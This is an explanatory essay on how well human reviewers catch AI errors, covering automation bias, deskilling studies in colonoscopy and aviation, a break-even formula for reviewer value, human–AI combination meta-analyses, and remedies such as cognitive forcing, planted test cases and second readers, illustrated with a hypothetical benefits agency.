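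Weaker supervision becomes dangerous when the system suddenly gets worse. If a faulty data import raises the error rate from 0.1 to 10 percent overnight, the agency's 300 daily files will contain about 30 errors. Caseworkers who still catch 80 percent of errors would miss six of them, but those who now catch only 40 percent would miss 18, at least until they noticed the change. The agency could also wrongly let the system handle more serious cases because it assumes caseworkers still catch as many errors as they used to.

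That mistake is hard to discover because errors are rare. If a caseworker catches six of the 11 errors in a year, her underlying correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 percent. The agency also won't know there were 11 unless somebody finds the five she missed.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They used the tool on some days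 and worked without it on others.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and an association remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed.

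The study was observational, and the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

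Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before the tool arrived. Earlier randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points. If the tool was as helpful in Poland, something other than deskilling probably lowered detection in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

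A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment, this last figure was not significantly different from the first.

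The two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary, which would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits. However, their trial does not rule out some lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and the improvement expected over that time could have hidden a loss.

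Other research on colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, although here too general improvement over time could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six.

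Losing a skill need not harm patients if doctors use their attention better elsewhere. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the tool to spot growths might spend more effort exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They add that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or misleading. Reviewers need those same abilities to catch the machine's errors. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their Polish study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

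Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even though the pilots seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This matches Bainbridge's concern about knowledge more closely than her concern about physical skill. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that hand-flying suffered among pilots with less practice.

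Studies of generative AI mostly concern people who are still learning. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need when they review AI-written code.

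The quiz suggests that the assistant kept the engineers from learning new skills, the difficulty that Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of operators. Because the quiz followed a single task, it can't show that they lost skills they already had. Scientific American reports a case of skill loss after long use of an older technology, an automated system without AI. When an employer took the system away from accountants who had used it for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

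### When the machine takes over more of the task

Automation can also improve by doing more of the work, even if it makes errors just as often. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of earlier experiments to examine the effects of machines taking over more stages of a task or gaining more authority within them. More automation improved performance while the machine worked properly but worsened it when the machine failed, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most pronounced once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

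At the benefits agency, the critical step would be moving from presenting analysed records to recommending "suspend". A caseworker who receives only the records has to work out what they mean before deciding. With a recommendation, she can decide without doing that work, and she may not have done it when the recommendation is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this pattern applies to complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report not finding it when licensed operators worked in a realistic nuclear control room simulation. These operators knew the plant and had trained for its failures, unlike participants in many laboratory experiments, who learn an unfamiliar task shortly before the test.

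Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study was not a proper test. Among other objections, they said that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the automation had helped, and that it may have had too few participants to detect a loss. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they do not establish that the laboratory results hold for trained crews. In any case, the agency's caseworkers are not much like reactor operators, since they work through their files alone and have had no simulator training for system failures.

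## When do a person and an AI together beat either alone?

A person who reviews a machine's decisions corrects some of its errors but also changes some decisions that were right. Her review makes the decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors (her correction rate) and spoils a share *s* of its right answers (her spoiling rate). The final decision is right if the AI was right and she left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

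accuracy of the pair = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone is right with probability *a*. The pair therefore does better only if the corrections, (1 − a)c, outnumber the spoiled answers, as. Rearranged, the condition is:

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

A reviewer makes an AI's decisions more accurate only if her correction rate (the share of the AI's errors she fixes) divided by her spoiling rate (the share of its correct decisions she makes wrong) is greater than the odds that the AI is right. For an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the odds are 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, so her correction rate must be more than 19 times her spoiling rate.

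| AI's accuracy | c ÷ s must exceed | Spoiling rate at which a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% |

A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on, because it leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. In 1,000 files, an AI that is 95 percent accurate leaves 50 errors and 950 right answers, while one that is 99 percent accurate leaves 10 errors and 990 right answers. As errors become rarer, she may also correct a smaller share of them, though she may wrongly change a smaller share of the right answers too.

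The trusting caseworker described earlier, who catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 5 percent of right ones, has a ratio of 12. She improves on an AI that is up to about 92 percent accurate, but the agency would do better without her if the AI were 95 percent accurate. The sceptic's ratio is just over five, so she stops helping once the AI is about 84 percent accurate.

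A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can improve on it only by choosing well which cases to override. Suppose a caseworker ignores the AI, her answer is always final, and she is right in 85 percent of cases, whether or not the AI is right. If there are only two possible answers, she corrects 85 percent of the AI's errors and overturns 15 percent of its right answers, so the pair is right 85 percent of the time, as she would be alone.

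### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that tasks scored differently can be pooled. A positive number means the pair did better.

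| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This loss was concentrated in choices between fixed options, such as "suspend" or "continue", and most high-impact decisions are choices of this kind. The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes.

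One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks. In classifying bird photographs, the AI alone was right about 73 percent of the time, people alone about 81 percent, and people with the AI about 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right only 55 percent of the time and people with the AI 69 percent. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, people could improve on it in either one only by correcting its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. They must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors on the bird photographs to reach 90 percent, but on the hotel reviews they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

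Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but the review didn't test it directly.

The results behind the average also vary widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the review provides little evidence about other arrangements. Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers in the review and found tentative evidence of better results where participants found out whether their answers had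 been right.

Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (a shortfall of 0.35, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments). Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison was exploratory. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

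Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether an AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI, which an agency needs to know if it relies on a human reviewer as a safeguard. Comparing a person and an AI together with a person alone is still the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI.

### Physicians with chatbots

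Some of the clearest comparisons of people, AI, and the two together come from medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources and were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups.

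*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial of treatment decisions, had a better result. Its 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving the information in stages. Physicians with the chatbot scored 43.0 percent on average, compared with 35.7 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, so physicians did better with the AI's help, but not measurably better than the AI alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is imprecise because it rests on 25 sets of answers, and the true difference could be seven or more points in either direction. Physicians with the chatbot also took about two minutes longer per case.

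In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They could revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the man and from 63 to 80 percent for the woman. The study used only one case. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

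The most realistic of these trials used spoken consultations with simulated patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. Physicians working without the assistant could not use any other diagnostic aid, so the gain was probably larger than it would be in normal practice. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

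These gains are all measured against physicians working without AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such studies and found that the pair did not always do better than the AI alone in those that tested both. The evidence supports giving physicians a good chatbot, but it doesn't establish that a physician makes the chatbot's answers more reliable.

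### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

A person can fail to improve on an AI even when she has useful information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probability estimates, which were based on the X-ray alone. They judged accuracy against a standard set by five experienced chest specialists.

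By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own towards them, but did not perform better on average. They did perform better when they had the patient's clinical history, which means they had something to add.

The flat average combines two opposite effects. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first was that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, they gave it about a quarter of full weight, and gave their own evidence nearly full weight. That mistake alone would have made the AI less helpful but not harmful, because the radiologists would still have moved in the right direction.

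The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50 percent, while the AI's estimate is 30 percent. Because 30 is well above 10, she may take it as further evidence of disease and raise her own estimate. But the AI's estimate reflects the shadow she has already counted, and a lower estimate based on the same shadow should probably lower hers. When the AI's estimates were between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists' average estimates rose, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

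This result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, in which people follow machines too readily, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow its mistakes in particular cases. Results also varied among the radiologists, 48 percent of whom improved with the AI.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' judgements would have been only modestly more accurate than the AI alone, scoring 0.88 rather than 0.85. These scores are AUCs, which measure the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy gave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. The AI was an older image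 classifier, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### What makes the two complementary

Two judges complement each other when one tends to be right where the other is wrong. Imagine that the benefits agency's AI gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong, while a caseworker working alone gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, she would correctly decide 45 of the 50 files the AI gets wrong and make mistakes on 95 of the 950 it gets right, so they would disagree on 140 files. The agency ends up with her 100 errors if her answer always stands, and with the AI's 50 if she always defers to it. But if she insists on her answer in 30 of the 45 files where she is right and only 20 of the 95 where she is wrong, the total falls to 40 errors, fewer than either would make alone.

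Now suppose the caseworker reads only the system's summary and makes 40 of the system's 50 errors too. Even perfect judgement about when to object would leave those 40 in place. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns similarly that in research, people and machines may make correlated judgements because they rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. The simulated consultations offer some evidence of such shared errors. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who couldn't see that suggestion still listed a matching diagnosis first about 39 percent of the time, according to Cusacovich and colleagues. Those cases were deliberately hard, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary practice.

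A person and an AI most reliably make different errors when they have different information. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn something that isn't in any record, such as why she has funeral money in her account. A colleague who rereads the same bank statement as the AI is more likely to repeat its mistake. However, the radiologists had the clinical history, which the AI lacked, and still gained nothing on average from using the AI.

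They also needed to know which cases each of them handled well. The telephone call helps here too, because the caseworker knows that the system lacks the fact she has just learned. If she overrides it only for reasons like this, she keeps her spoiling rate low. A general feeling that a file looks wrong is a less reliable reason to override, especially if the AI is usually better at reading files than she is.

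### When a few errors are catastrophic

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it can be the wrong measure when some errors kill people or ruin their lives. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this objection and note that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

The break-even condition can take this into account. Count each error by the harm it does, and review is worthwhile if:

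c ÷ s > [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [harm from a spoiled answer ÷ harm from an uncorrected error]

If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the ratio a reviewer must exceed to improve on a 95 percent accurate AI drops from 19 to 1.9. The trusting caseworker, with her ratio of 12, would then do much more good than harm. The harms could differ this much if the AI's errors were mostly wrongful suspensions and the caseworker's were mostly overpayments.

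The same adjustment can also weaken the case for review. When a mistaken override is the catastrophic error, as in Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes, the bar rises above 19.

The correction rate in this formula also has to be the rate for the errors that matter. If the dangerous errors are the subtle kind that reviewers mostly missed in the greenhouse gas experiment, reviewers can have a good overall correction rate and still miss most of them. In the GPT-4 assistance trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions on average, but 7.7 percent of their responses carried a risk of severe harm, compared with 7.5 percent without it. The scoring did not deduct points for bad answers, so the average could rise without any reduction in dangerous advice.

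Giving more weight to severe errors gives people a larger role, though not necessarily as reviewers. When Agarwal and colleagues assumed that a missed diagnosis cost less than 100 dollars, the best policy left almost every X-ray to the AI. As they raised that cost, the share of X-rays involving a radiologist rose to 51 percent, and in most of those cases the radiologist did better without seeing the AI's estimate.

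## What makes human reviewers catch more errors?

A remedy for missed errors should help reviewers correct more of the AI's wrong recommendations without leading them to overturn too many more of the right ones. A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every error, but she would also overturn every correct recommendation. Studies of remedies often report only one of these two rates, or a single score that combines them, so a remedy may help less than it appears to.

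### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the machine's. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

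When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants with cognitive forcing found the right one 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Participants without AI found it 49 percent of the time, so cognitive forcing only partly offset the effect of the AI's wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 percent with it, 56 without). Participants with forcing corrected more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. Since the AI was right three times out of four, these averages imply that their accuracy when it was right was roughly 67 percent, against 72 without forcing. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better if they liked and trusted their version of the system less, so an agency that lets caseworkers choose their preferred software may end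 up with the less safe option.

A later trial with physicians did not find the same result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI helping them had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first ten cases, 60 percent in the second ten, 50 percent in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise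 their answer. The others saw the recommendation first.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's output scored 52 percent, while those who saw it first scored 65 percent. This is good reason to doubt that answering first helps, but weak evidence that it does harm. The difference in how the two groups' scores changed across the blocks was statistically significant. But each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The groups also did about equally well over the whole experiment.

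Physicians who judged the sounds before seeing the AI's advice stayed equally accurate in their first answers throughout, but lost accuracy when they revised them. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent of all participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly about changes.

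Making reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer may help only when they have good reason to stand by their own. Someone who sees rice on a plate knows it is there even if the AI misses it, but someone listening for a faint heart murmur has more reason to doubt their judgment. If this explanation is right, answering first would help a caseworker who notices the wrong name on a bank statement more than one who is unsure which kinds of income count.

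### Warnings and confidence signals

Cognitive forcing takes extra effort on every case, so an organisation may prefer to tell reviewers which cases need a closer look. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version of this by showing participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

A more elaborate warning had a better result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the team that ran the earlier chatbot trial in Pakistan. The team gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard benchmark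 and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two signals together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure helped. The score also doesn't separate errors caught from good advice rejected. A larger uncertainty is how well the traffic light would work on natural errors. Other models may easily spot a mistake researchers inserted, but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could then make matters worse by giving the physician another reason to trust it. At the benefits agency, a warning would be more trustworthy if it came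 from a separate fact, such as a mismatch between the names on the claim and the bank account.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to show a reviewer where the machine's reasoning went wrong, and it can do this when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Suppose a system flags a claim with the explanation "Undeclared income: a payment of £900 on 3 March" and a link to the bank statement. A caseworker can check the account holder's name in seconds. The explanation "Spending pattern typical of undeclared work" does not help her much, because she would have to investigate the whole claim to check it.

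Even an explanation that is hard to check can make the system look competent. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and treat its presence as a general sign of quality. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

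Making an explanation easy to check may not be enough either. In the meal experiment, participants with explanations saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the picture. They still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who had to think or wait first.

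### Planted test cases

Airports have long tested their security screeners with planted cases. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners get almost no practice at finding them, and people tend to miss rare targets. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software plants an item in about 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, she examines the image again without the planted item. If it did not, staff inspect the bag further.

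Threat images planted in X-ray baggage scans are meant to keep screeners alert by making targets less rare and giving regular feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, infer this benefit from research on rarity and motivation, without comparing screening with and without the images. People are less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so planted images may also lead screeners to report more harmless bags.

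The evidence is stronger for using planted cases to measure reviewers' performance. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, but they detected a higher share of planted images than of real items. Planted cases are therefore useful for comparing reviewers or following changes over time, but a reviewer who catches 90 percent of them may catch fewer than 90 percent of real errors.

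Unrealistic test cases may explain part of this difference. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, 51 screeners judged 34 percent of a sample of planted images unrealistic in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Detection of planted images also rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before.

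The benefits agency could plant files based on mistakes that claimants exposed on appeal, with the names and amounts changed. These would be more realistic than invented errors. The software would have to withdraw each planted file as soon as the caseworker decided it, so that no letter went out. One planted file a day would be 2 percent of each caseworker's 50 files.

### A second reader

A second reviewer may catch errors the first one missed, but the effect depends on who can overturn the system's recommendation. Suppose the system is right in 950 of 1,000 files, and two caseworkers each catch 60 percent of its wrong recommendations, wrongly reject 5 percent of its correct ones, and make their mistakes independently. The last column counts a missed error as ten times as harmful as a correct recommendation wrongly rejected.

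| Who can overturn the system | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions left | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One reader | 30 | 48 | 68 | 248 |
| Either of two readers | 42 | 93 | 101 | 173 |
| Two readers, only if both object | 18 | 2 | 34 | 322 |

Requiring both readers to object leads to the fewest wrong decisions, but treating one reader's objection as enough leads to the least harm because it catches the most serious errors. An agency should decide whether it wants the fewest wrong decisions or the least harm before it hires the second reader.

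The figures for two readers are optimistic because real readers make some of the same mistakes, especially if both see the system's recommendation or the same misleading summary. A second reader who knows the first one's decision may also simply agree with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people overseeing an AI that graded students' tests wanted to exchange views with other reviewers. Reviewers could keep their judgements independent by recording their answers separately before talking. Reading all 300 files twice would also leave the six caseworkers four and a half minutes per reading instead of nine.

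### Limits on workload

Screeners at European airports are allowed to examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) examined whether such limits help. In a laboratory experiment, screeners worked for an hour, either without a break or with ten minutes off after every 20. Performance held steady in both groups and was no better with breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners worked for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They found fewer planted items as time went on, but only when examining many images per minute.

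These results suggest that pace matters more than the length of a session, although busy periods in the field study may have differed in other ways. If so, a limit on cases per hour would protect claimants better than a compulsory break after which the caseworker has to catch up. The limit should depend on what the caseworker has to check, since making a telephone call takes longer than reading a bank statement.

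A limit also works only if unread files wait, which they do not at an agency that *suspends unless stopped*.

### Accountability

Holding reviewers responsible for their decisions is supposed to make them check more carefully. According to work by Sterz and others, which Faas and colleagues cite, an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Accountability can improve her motivation, but it doesn't provide the other three.

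Requiring people to check everything can even weaken their motivation. In the grading workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that gave their judgement a purpose, such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

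Accountability can also encourage errors. If a manager reprimands caseworkers for overpayments but never hears about wrongful suspensions, the caseworkers have a reason to agree with a recommendation to suspend payments. Airports face a similar risk when they reward or penalise screeners for the share of planted weapons they find, because a screener can raise her score by stopping more bags, including harmless ones.

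Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians share accountability with hospitals and developers for malfunctions that show up only across many cases, since hospitals and developers are better placed to monitor them. They did not test this, but the physicians in their study failed to notice when an AI's performance fell from 90 percent to zero, which supports the suggestion.

### Practice without the machine

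Regularly working without AI recommendations could preserve the skills reviewers need to catch errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that assessing each case independently before seeing the AI's answer might do the same, though it takes extra time. Their experiment was too short to show whether it preserves skills.

Having reviewers do some work without AI also lets an organisation see how AI changes their decisions. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports, with and without AI. With the better of two AI models, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right without the AI and wrong with it. An organisation that looked only at final accuracy would see the improvement but miss those 33 cases.

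### How an organisation can measure its reviewers

Many organisations could easily count how often reviewers override the machine, but the override rate is a poor measure of their performance. It adds together corrected errors and spoiled right answers:

override rate = (1 − a)c + as

Here *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *s* the spoiling rate. The override rate is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error plus the share in which she spoils a right answer. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 80:

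| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 70 | 10 | 8% | 40 |
| Caseworker B | 20 | 60 | 8% | 140 |

Reviewer A removes more than half of the system's errors, while Reviewer B makes the decisions worse. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or caseworkers may have stopped checking.

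Planted cases can measure the two rates separately: cases with known errors give the correction rate, and cases with recommendations known to be right give the spoiling rate. Airports can often measure only the correction rate. Buser and colleagues could calculate how many planted weapons screeners found, but not how often they wrongly suspected a harmless bag. They note that planting complete images of harmless bags would make it possible to measure these false alarms.

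With both rates, an agency can also separate a caseworker's skill from her willingness to object. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(correction rate) − z(spoiling rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means the caseworker is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and zero means she objects to both equally often. The trusting caseworker from earlier, with rates of 60 and 5 percent, has a d′ of 1.90. The sceptic, with 80 and 15 percent, has 1.88. They are about equally skilled, and the sceptic catches more errors only because she objects more readily. Better evidence or training could raise d′, whereas telling caseworkers which mistakes do more harm would mainly change how readily they object. The formula relies on assumptions that Buser finds unsuitable for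 X-ray screening, where she recommends a modified version, so an agency should always report the two rates as well.

Reliable results require many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly, provided the images were difficult enough. For decisions that affect the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which required an average of 214 images. At one planted error a day, a caseworker would need about five months to see 100. If she caught 60 of them, her underlying correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 69 percent. The agency could estimate the whole team's correction rate much sooner by combining all six caseworkers' results.

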